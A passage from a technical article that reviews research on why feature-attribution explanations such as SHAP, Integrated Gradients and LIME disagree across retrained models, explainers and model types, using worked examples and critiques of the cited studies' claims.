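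to the loss. Moving an amount $t$ of weight from one feature to the other costs $2(1-\rho)t^2$, while adding $t$ to both costs $2(1+\rho)t^2$. At $\rho=0.98$ the second change costs 99 times as much as the first. The ellipse of good models is therefore about ten times as long as it is wide, and its long axis runs in the direction that trades one feature for the other.

If the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking reverses once more than 0.1 of weight moves from the first feature to the second. At $\rho=0.98$, moving 0.1 adds 0.0004 to the loss, or about 0.04 percent of the variance of the predictions. With uncorrelated features it would add fifty times as much, 0.02. If the best weights were 0.9 and 0.1, reversing the ranking at $\rho=0.98$ would add 0.0064. Two features are thus most likely to change places when they are strongly correlated and similarly important.

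Models can also disagree when their features are not strongly correlated. Laberge and colleagues predicted house prices after removing one feature from every pair with a rank correlation above 0.55. They considered all models whose error was within about 200 dollars of the smallest error. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, these models disagreed on whether having no garage raised or lowered the prediction.

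### The theorem and its premise

*The Attribution Impossibility* formalizes this ambiguity in a theorem about three conditions on rankings by global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever that model gives $j$ the larger importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

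The premise, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model gives $j$ more importance than $k$ and another gives $k$ more than $j$. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. Completeness requires the ranking to place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Stability requires the same order for every model. But one of the models gives $k$ more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

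The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, but whether the models for a given dataset satisfy the premise is an empirical question. Nearly all of the result's substance is in that premise. The paper's appendix describes the impossibility as trivial once a single fixed ranking has to agree with models that conflict.

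The theorem also doesn't show how often the order changes. It applies whether half of all retrained models reverse a pair of features or only one in a million does. A hospital would consider the first rate a serious problem but might never notice the second.

The paper supports the premise with a symmetry argument. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the distribution of patients and outcomes unchanged, and that the type of model can use either feature in either role. Then swapping the features' roles in any model that gives them unequal importance produces a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. If training also treats the features alike, both orders are equally likely, so two independent runs rank them in opposite orders half the time.

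This argument also applies to uncorrelated features. Two independent features with equal effects would swap places at random, but their attributions might be 0.50 and 0.49, and few readers would care about the order. Correlation makes the swaps matter because it allows equally good models to have attributions of 0.9 and 0.1. Exact symmetry is also rare. Age and blood pressure, for example, don't have identical relationships with death. For real features, one has to measure how often the order changes.

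### How boosting can favour one feature

XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which trains each new tree to predict the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that this process favours whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use. That tree removes part of the shared signal, leaving less for the other feature to explain. The researchers argue that the first feature keeps a slight advantage in later rounds, which accumulates over many trees.

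*The Attribution Impossibility* derives a size for this effect. It lets the first feature compete with its full variance of 1, and the other with only the variance that the first can't predict, $1-\rho^2$. Over $T$ trees, the two features then receive

$$\frac{T}{2-\rho^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

splits, a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. With 100 trees and $\rho=0.9$, that is 84 splits against 16, or 5.26 to 1. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the attributions have the same ratio.

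The researchers tested the formula on 2,000 artificial cases with ten features in two correlated groups, using 100 trees and 30 seeds for each setting. The measured ratios were mostly far from the prediction:

| | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| One-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
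| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's variance. Cutting a normally distributed feature at its mean and replacing each half by its average retains $2/\pi$, or about 64 percent, of the variance. The paper therefore changes the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ and estimates $\alpha$ from the measurements. For one-split trees, $\alpha$ is 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.95 at $\rho=0.9$, close to the measured 1.99. With this $\alpha$, the corrected ratio cannot exceed 2.5, whereas the original grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

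For deeper trees, most of the imbalance doesn't depend on correlation. At depth 10, the ratio was already 2.23 at $\rho=0.3$ and rose only to 2.62 at $\rho=0.95$. At depth 3, it hardly changed. The paper recommends treating its ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions, but at $\rho=0.95$ even that overstates their accuracy.

The proposed mechanism also has a weak step, because removing shared signal doesn't by itself give the first feature a lasting advantage. Suppose the simplest linear version of boosting is fitted to the outcome $x_1+x_2$ with $\rho=0.9$, so that each feature has a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. If the first round adds $0.19x_1$ to the model, the residual's covariance with $x_1$ falls to 1.71, but its covariance with $x_2$ falls only to 1.729. The next round therefore picks $x_2$, and later rounds alternate between the two features. Trees aren't linear, however, and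 noise in a particular sample can favour one feature round after round.

The experiments in the companion paper support part of the account. In a group of five equally important features with $\rho=0.9$, a single boosted model concentrated more of the importance on one feature as the number of trees grew. The average over independently trained models stayed flat, but this comparison can't identify the mechanism, because averaging would even out random differences from any source.

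A single model of about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings at every correlation tested. Its average rank correlation between runs fell from 0.955 with uncorrelated features to 0.927 at $\rho=0.95$. But even with uncorrelated features, which have no shared signal for one of them to absorb, its rankings were less stable than those of an ordinary tuned model (0.972). It also predicted less accurately, with an error of 0.733 against 0.613 at $\rho=0.9$. Correlation clearly makes these rankings less reproducible, but the experiments don't establish that the first feature's head start is the reason.

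### Random forests and Lasso

A random forest trains each tree separately on its own resample of the data, so trees are not fitted to the residuals of earlier trees. Two interchangeable features will each get about half of the splits that use either one. If 1,000 splits are divided between them at random, each gets 500 on average with a standard deviation of 16, so a typical result is 516 to 484, a ratio of 1.07. The ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

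The order of the two features is still random, however many trees the forest has. The advantage of forests is that a swap involves only a small difference in importance. A reader can see from the importance values that the features are practically tied, but not from the ranking alone.

Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets some weights to exactly zero. It can still keep more than one feature from a correlated group. For the outcome $x_1+x_2$, again with $\rho=0.9$, minimizing half the mean squared error plus $0.19(|w_1|+|w_2|)$ has a unique solution, which gives both features a weight of 0.9. *The Attribution Impossibility* is therefore too strong in assuming that lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite for any $\rho$ above zero.

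Lasso does tend to drop features when the correlation is very high. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the features' covariances with the outcome in a particular sample, then as long as both weights are positive,

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.98$, a difference of 0.02 between the covariances becomes a difference of 1 between the weights. If the penalty keeps the total weight below 1, the weaker feature gets zero. A new sample of patients could easily reverse such a small difference in covariance, and the other feature would then get all the weight. A new random seed wouldn't change the weights, because the solution is unique for fixed data. The paper didn't test its claims about random forests or Lasso in experiments.

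### Flip rates in the breast cancer data

The best-known example in *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe cell nuclei from 569 tissue samples with 30 features. The researchers trained 50 XGBoost models. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which measure the largest nuclei in each sample, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 percent. Mean area and the mean number of concave points are also strongly correlated, at 0.82, but they differ more in importance, and their flip rate was 2 percent.

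The paper uses two definitions of the flip rate. The first is the share of pairs of models that rank the two features in opposite orders, and the second is the share of models that have the less common order. With 50 models, a flip rate of 48 percent means a split of 19 to 31 by the first definition and 24 to 26 by the second. Both splits are close to even, but the difference matters for rarer reversals. If one model in ten reverses the order, the flip rate is about 18 percent by the first definition and 10 percent by the second.

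A simple formula relates the second kind of flip rate to the two conditions from the linear model. If the average gap between two importances is $\Delta$, and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the share of models with the less common order is approximately

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Similar importance makes $\Delta$ small, and correlation makes $\sigma$ large. Worst perimeter and worst area had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, for which the formula gives 44 percent.

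Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula worked well when the gap was at least half a standard deviation. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted an average flip rate of 40 percent, but the measured average was 18 percent. These pairs therefore usually flipped much less often than a coin toss would, perhaps because many consisted of features that the models barely used and that often tied at zero.

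The 48 percent comes from both the seed and the data split, because each seed also produced a new division into training and test data. The models therefore learned from different patients, and the explanations covered different ones. Of the 435 pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10 percent. With the data fixed, that number fell to the 102 mentioned at the start, though at least one pair still had a flip rate of about 50 percent.

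XGBoost varies with the seed only if it trains each tree on a random subset of the rows or columns. When the researchers turned this subsampling off, all 50 models gave the same ranking. They then kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the rows, and 45 pairs became unstable, compared with 67 when XGBoost did the subsampling.

Caraker and colleagues separated the two sources more cleanly on artificial data with $\rho=0.9$. They combined seven datasets with seven seeds for training and choosing the model. The seeds accounted for 41 percent of the variation in importance, the datasets for 38 percent, and the interaction between them and noise for the rest.

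Neural networks were less stable than XGBoost on the breast cancer data, with 380 unstable pairs. The networks' explanations came from Kernel SHAP, which adds its own sampling error, so the researchers also reran it 20 times on one fixed network. Only 47 pairs were unstable in those reruns, which means most of the instability came from retraining.

It is less clear how much two features must differ before their order settles. With a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between their true effects was enough to eliminate flips, while at 0.99 even a difference of 1.0 left a flip rate of 48 percent. The paper's tables conflict at a correlation of 0.9, where one gives a flip rate of 48 percent for a difference of 0.2 and another gives zero.

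### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 percent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models reversed the pair's order. By this definition, 52 datasets were unstable, or 68 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 77 percent.

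A dataset counted as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair of features anywhere in the ranking, so a swap between the 40th and 41st features counted the same as a swap between the first and second. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could be unstable, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35 percent were unstable, compared with 93 percent of the rest.

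The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. It gives the survey's power, the probability of detecting such a pair, as 32 percent in one place and about 60 percent in another. The figures differ because, by the paper's calculations, the first applies to a pair that 10 percent of all possible models would reverse and the second to a pair that 15 percent would reverse.

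But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. A pair that only 5 percent of models would reverse has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 20 such independent pairs, at least one would cross it 79 percent of the time, and the survey would count the dataset as unstable. The 68 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

The result also depends on the settings. The researchers tried three settings for the size and speed of boosting on eight of the datasets. Four datasets were unstable under all three, and two more were unstable under at least one. Six of the nine datasets that the paper classes as healthcare-related were unstable, though one of the nine concerns software defects.

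Correlated features don't always cause instability. Across 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, an applicant's age had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit history, but age was about three times as important, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

### Published rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* also reports a "replication study" of published SHAP rankings for the breast cancer data. It lists four pairs of features that it says earlier publications presented as stable:

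| Features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

The paper doesn't name any of these publications, and the flip rates come from its own 50 models. The table shows that a study relying on one XGBoost model of this kind could easily have reported the opposite order, but not that any published study was wrong. To replicate a particular published ranking, researchers would have to rebuild the model with the original data preparation and settings and check whether they got the same ranking.

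These particular swaps would also do little harm, because radius, perimeter and area all describe the size of a nucleus, and a pathologist would draw much the same conclusion from any of them. Swaps matter more when people would act differently depending on the feature. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, including salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model.

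### Whether explanations ought to differ

Conflicting rankings may each be faithful to their own model, like the hospital's two attributions. If two models work differently, correct explanations of them should differ too. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this "model relativism". They see explanations as a way to choose between models that predict equally well, for instance by finding out which uses a protected attribute such as race. An explanation that was the same for every good model would not help with that choice.

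In one example, a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 makes similar predictions to a second model with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature's weight is about 2.3 times the second's in one model and 1.7 times in the other. Many evaluation methods compare only the order and signs of an explanation with those of the weights, so they would give any given explanation the same score for both models.

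Caraker and colleagues accept that if a model uses one of two correlated features and ignores the other, an attribution that gives all the importance to the first is legitimate. This limits their claim that a SHAP-based audit for discrimination is a coin toss when a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is correlated with an equally important feature. The claim applies only to audits of separately trained models. An auditor who examines the one model a lender uses, with an exact explainer and a fixed background, will get the same answer every time.

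The duplicated measurement is a harder case for model relativism. Rawal and colleagues also hold that an explanation shouldn't depend on how a model behaves on inputs that don't occur in the data. The models with $a=0.9$ and $a=0.1$ behave identically for every real patient, so by this principle they should have the same explanation. Rawal and colleagues' test, AXE, measures how well the model's predictions can be recovered from the features an explanation ranks highest. Either column is enough to recover them perfectly, so AXE would give (1.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.8) the same score for both models.

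The difference between the two models could still matter later. If a software fault set the first column to zero for a patient whose true value was 2, one model would predict 0.2 and the other 1.8. An engineer responsible for one of the models would want to know in advance which column it relied on, and only an explanation of that specific model would show this.

Laberge and colleagues focus instead on users who want to learn about the task. They give the example of five neural networks trained on artificial data in which the outcome depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way. All five predicted well, with errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. For a case in which the two features had the same value, four of the networks gave $x_2$ the larger attribution. The fifth, which had the second-smallest error, gave $x_1$ the larger attribution.

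Each of these explanations may accurately describe its network, but a majority vote among the networks would have led to the false conclusion that $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$ in the data. The theorem still allows a partial ranking that leaves this pair unordered. All five networks ranked both features above $x_3$, and that order is much more likely to reflect the task.

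## How the choice of method and model type changes the explanation

Before any random seed has an effect, an engineer has to choose an explainer, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and a type of model, such as a neural network or boosted trees. Changing the explainer does not affect the model or its predictions, but changing the type of model replaces the function being explained.

### Several answers about one model

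Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$ and a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, for which the output is 9. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, four common methods give these attributions:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9 | 6 | How fast does the output change if the feature rises slightly from its present value? |
| Gradient × Input | 9 | 18 | How much would the output change if that slope held all the way from zero? |
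| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 6 | If both features grow in step from the baseline, how much of the rise comes from each? |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 4.5 | How much does the output change, on average over both orders, when the feature switches from its baseline value to its actual one? |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, Integrated Gradients ranks $x_2$ first, and the Shapley values are tied. The calculations are all exact, so more computation would not bring the results closer together.

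Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ here because Integrated Gradients uses the function's slopes along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, while the Shapley value uses only the outputs at the four corners. Along the path, the slopes with respect to the first and second inputs are $9\alpha^2$ and $6\alpha^2$, so the attributions are $\int_0^1 9\alpha^2\,d\alpha=3$ and $3\int_0^1 6\alpha^2\,d\alpha=6$. The output is 0 at every corner except $(1,3)$, so the Shapley value gives the two inputs equal attributions.

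Changing the baseline changes both results, as it did for the alarm model. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, both methods assign all 9 points to $x_2$, and with a baseline of $(0,3)$, they assign all 9 to $x_1$.

SHAP users also have to decide what to do with correlated features. The version described so far, marginal SHAP, fills in absent features from the background data regardless of the patient's other values. Conditional SHAP averages over cases that match the patient on the features that are present:

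$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and a patient has a value of 2 for each. Marginal SHAP gives attributions of $(2,0)$. In conditional SHAP, knowing that $x_2=2$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to $2\rho$, so the attributions are $(2-\rho,\ \rho)$. At $\rho=0.9$ they are 1.1 and 0.9, so a feature the model never uses gets almost half the total.

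The conditional version can make explanations more reproducible. For the measurement that a hospital recorded twice, it gives $(1,1)$ however the model divides its weight between the two columns, so retraining would not change the explanation. But an engineer could not use it to find out which column the model depends on. The program also has to estimate the conditional averages from data, which is difficult with many features and adds another source of error.

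### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between explainers in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one of the 25 thought that the sizes of attributions from different explainers were not comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up a prediction. The data scientists instead compared the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions.

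Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, four of which compare the top features. Suppose one explainer lists, in order, age (raises the risk), blood pressure (raises) and pulse (lowers), and another lists age (raises), pulse (lowers) and blood pressure (lowers). Their feature agreement is 3/3 because the lists contain the same features. Sign agreement is 2/3 because blood pressure changes direction. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only age keeps its place. Signed rank agreement, which requires the same place and sign, is also 1/3. The other two measures are Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, both for features that the user selects.

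The researchers then applied six explainers (LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) to models of tabular data, news texts and photographs. They used so many samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so random variation from sampling should account for little of the disagreement between explainers.

One of the models was a neural network that predicted the COMPAS score, an American rating of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two also multiply by how far the feature is from zero. The same pattern appears in the small model above, where the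 Gradient × Input attributions, 9 and 18, are three times those from Integrated Gradients, but the gradient puts the features in the opposite order.

Feature agreement was among the higher scores on COMPAS, but this is weak evidence of consistency. The dataset has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three features. Two random lists would share 3.6 on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71.

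The explainers disagreed more on news texts, where the features are words. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

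Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the pairs that included it, but Gradient × Input in only 7 percent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third relied on intuition about the case. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86 percent had no principled approach, combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14.

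Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition defeats much of the purpose of explaining a model. A radiologist who did so would keep the heatmap that highlighted the lungs and discard the one that highlighted a metal token, even if the model relied on the token. Choosing this way also makes it easy to report only the convenient explanation.

### Whether the same explainers always disagree

Users could plan for disagreement between explainers if the same pairs always disagreed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a dataset of news texts, changing only the starting weights, and kept those with similar accuracy. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five explainers by how similar their explanations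 were.

No pair of methods was the least similar on every dataset and measure, and the choice of measure could reverse the result. Gradients and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair on all three tabular datasets by Euclidean distance, but typically the least similar pair on two of the three by the overlap of their top features. A likely reason is that both methods used slopes of the predicted probability, which are tiny when a network is confident, so their explanations can be close in Euclidean distance even when they rank the features differently.

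Some of the distance between Kernel SHAP and the other explainers in this comparison would also appear between two runs of Kernel SHAP. On the news texts, two Kernel SHAP runs on the same network and text were still 0.95 apart on average at the sample size used for the comparison, the largest tested. Two LIME runs were 0.01 apart on average.

Explainers also differ in how consistent their results are when a model is retrained. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared six explainers on networks that predicted cancer survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. They used data from 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer and trained 50 networks per type, each on a different selection of patients. For each explainer, they measured how much the top 100 genes overlapped between networks.

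Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values among the patients and records how much the accuracy drops, had a median Kuncheva index of about 0.02. This corresponds to about seven shared genes between two lists of 100, while two random lists would share five on average. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, had a median above 0.41 for one type of brain tumour, or about 44 shared genes.

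Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of permutation importance to correlated genes. If other genes carry the same information, shuffling one barely affects accuracy, so most genes score close to zero and their order is random. The networks were also weak predictors. Their median concordance (the share of patient pairs a model puts in the right order of survival) was 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so shuffling a gene could not reduce accuracy much. The low index therefore doesn't show that permutation importance would do as badly with a few distinct features and an accurate model.

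Zuo and colleagues rate DeepSHAP the best of the six overall, because its explanations were comparatively stable and its top genes were most often associated with survival when tested one at a time. But layer-wise relevance propagation found the genes with the most support in cancer databases, though such databases favour heavily studied genes.

### Changing the type of model

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the model type. Using hospital records, they trained a neural network and boosted trees to predict which patients on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. They explained the network with SHAP and with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction backwards through the layers, and the trees with SHAP.

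Among correctly predicted deteriorations, an administrative feature such as length of stay ranked first in 2.7 percent of explanations from deep Taylor decomposition on a neural network, 13 percent from SHAP on the same type of network, and 37 percent from SHAP on boosted trees. This matters because doctors can treat low oxygen but can't change how long a patient has already stayed.

Brankovic and colleagues also report that all the methods agreed on the leading factor across five training runs in 84 percent of cases, but on the top two in only 20 percent. On a second task, predicting which children would be readmitted, the figures were 55 percent and less than 1 percent. The 84 percent is hard to reconcile with the figures for the administrative features, because if all the percentages referred to the same patients, the trees and the network would have had different leading factors for at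 least 34 percent of them. The figures may come from different groups of patients.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made a much larger comparison, on 24 public datasets. The main experiment used four kinds of tree-based model and logistic regression, and included only cases that all five models put in the same class. Two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, while a tree-based model and logistic regression had one of 0.42. A further experiment added neural networks:

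| Average rank correlation | Linear | Tree-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Tree-based | | 0.717 | 0.509 |
| Neural | | | 0.552 |

Explanations of linear models clearly agree more with one another than with explanations of other model types, and the same is true of tree-based models. Explanations of two neural networks agree only slightly more than those of a network and a tree-based model, which fits the large training variation that other studies have found.

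The choice of model can change what an auditor notices. For people in census data whom XGBoost and logistic regression put in the same income class, XGBoost's explanations mostly gave marital status, family relationship and occupation as the main factors, while logistic regression's gave education, sex and age. Only the logistic regression explanations would have alerted an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

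The alarm model shows how this can happen however much data there is. Suppose that fast pulse and low blood pressure each occur in half of patients, independently. A tree can represent the alarm exactly as $x_1x_2$. The best linear approximation is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14,$$

which exceeds ½ only when both signs are present, so it raises the alarm for exactly the same patients. For a patient with a fast pulse but normal blood pressure, SHAP gives $(+\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ for the linear model and $(+\tfrac18,-\tfrac38)$ for the tree. The two features matter equally in the first explanation, while blood pressure matters three times as much as pulse in the second.

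Thackshanaramana generalizes this into a theorem that the gap in agreement persists with unlimited data if the features interact and disappears if they don't. The second part is wrong. Suppose a patient's risk is their age plus the squared difference between their temperature and 37 °C. These features don't interact, but if fevers and low temperatures are equally common, a linear model gives temperature no weight, while trees can learn that both extremes are dangerous.

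The size of the measured gap is also uncertain. Two models count as making the same prediction if they choose the same class, even if one gives a probability of 51 percent and the other 99 percent. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model. Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP was small, but the two programs can handle absent features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using the same explainer throughout may also have contributed.

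A control experiment meant to rule out training variation doesn't do so, because the two XGBoost models it compared were probably identical. They were trained on the same data with different seeds, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random subsampling. Their feature attributions had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression.

### Whether raising a feature would raise the output

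In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a large class of explainers, a positive attribution can be no better than guessing for predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. The class covers explainers that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

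An explainer is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the same attribution as when that feature's function is the whole model.

Even in a model with one feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change in the feature would affect the output. Let $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=3x-2x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and a case at $x=1$. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at $x=1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. If the feature were income, a loan applicant told only that it contributed 1 to the score could not tell whether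 a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. The task is to decide which of two behaviours a model has when one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of the case, for example whether the output rises or falls. For any two behaviours, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that have them near the case and differ further away in such a way that the feature's attribution is the same. Any rule that decides from the attributions alone therefore satisfies

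$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case probabilities of recognizing each behaviour. A coin toss, with ½ for both, does equally well.

The proof requires a type of model flexible enough to behave this way, such as a moderately sized neural network, so it doesn't apply to linear models. It also requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the case. The result is a worst case, and ordinary training might never produce the models used in the proof.

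To see whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

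A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. To find out whether the model responds to a feature, one can try $n$ random values within $\delta$ of the present one and check whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, this test gives no false alarms, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

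With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90 percent with the same settings takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is still less than a tenth of the predictions in the default Kernel SHAP run for one patient with 20 features.

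### Agreement as evidence

Scientists often trust a result more when several methods with different weaknesses produce it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this principle to explanations. If $E$ and $E'$ are two explainers with the same goal, they require that

$$d\big(E(z),T(E'(z))\big)<\varepsilon$$

for a prediction $z$, where $T$ converts one explainer's output into the format of the other, $d$ is a distance and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the context. The explanations must also differ when the models or predictions are sufficiently different. Without this second condition, two explainers that drew the same picture for every network would pass.

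Schuster and Boge add that each explainer must first meet similar conditions on its own, because several unreliable methods can agree by accident. Their argument is purely conceptual, and they leave open how strongly meeting the criteria would correlate with correct explanations.

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they make independent errors. If five methods each misidentify the leading factor for 20 percent of patients and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong for only 0.03 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent if they all fail for the same reason.

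Different explanation methods often fail for the same reason. Suppose a model predicts a risk 10 points lower if a patient receives a certain drug, which the records code as 1 if given and 0 if not. If Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME all use zero as the baseline, as they did in Müller and colleagues' experiments, they all give the drug an attribution of zero for a patient who didn't receive it. The patient's value equals the baseline, so none of the three measures how giving the drug would change the prediction. They would agree with each other but miss a 10-point effect that a plain gradient would show.

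SHAP and Integrated Gradients also both satisfy completeness, which forces them to agree on every model with a single feature, including $3x-2x^2$. Comparing them therefore can't reveal the error when a user misreads the attribution as a slope. SHAP and LIME can both query a model on combinations of feature values that no patient has, and the model's behavior there can distort both explanations.

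Developers can train a model so that explainers agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement a setting that developers control. Such training may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain correctly. But agreement between the explainers used in training would no longer be independent evidence that their explanations are correct, because developers trained the model to produce that agreement.

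*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean or a median is a statistic of a dataset. If three people earn 20, 30 and 100 thousand dollars, the mean is 50 thousand and the median is 30 thousand, and nobody would average the two or ask which is the true income. Statisticians choose between them according to what they want to know. The paper argues that attribution methods differ too much to be capturing the same notion of importance, and that researchers should say which specific question each method answers.

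This makes Schuster and Boge's requirement of a shared goal stricter than it first appears. They count explaining an individual decision as a goal that methods such as SHAP and LIME can share. But the four methods in the first table all explain an individual output and give different, correct answers, so requiring them to agree would mean rejecting correct explanations.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they are answering the same question. If a hospital asks for marginal Shapley values with a stated background dataset, Kernel SHAP and an exact calculation should give the same numbers, and any difference beyond sampling error means one of the programs is wrong. If the hospital wants to know whether lowering a patient's blood pressure by 10 points would change the model's output, it can run the model on the altered record and doesn't need an attribution.

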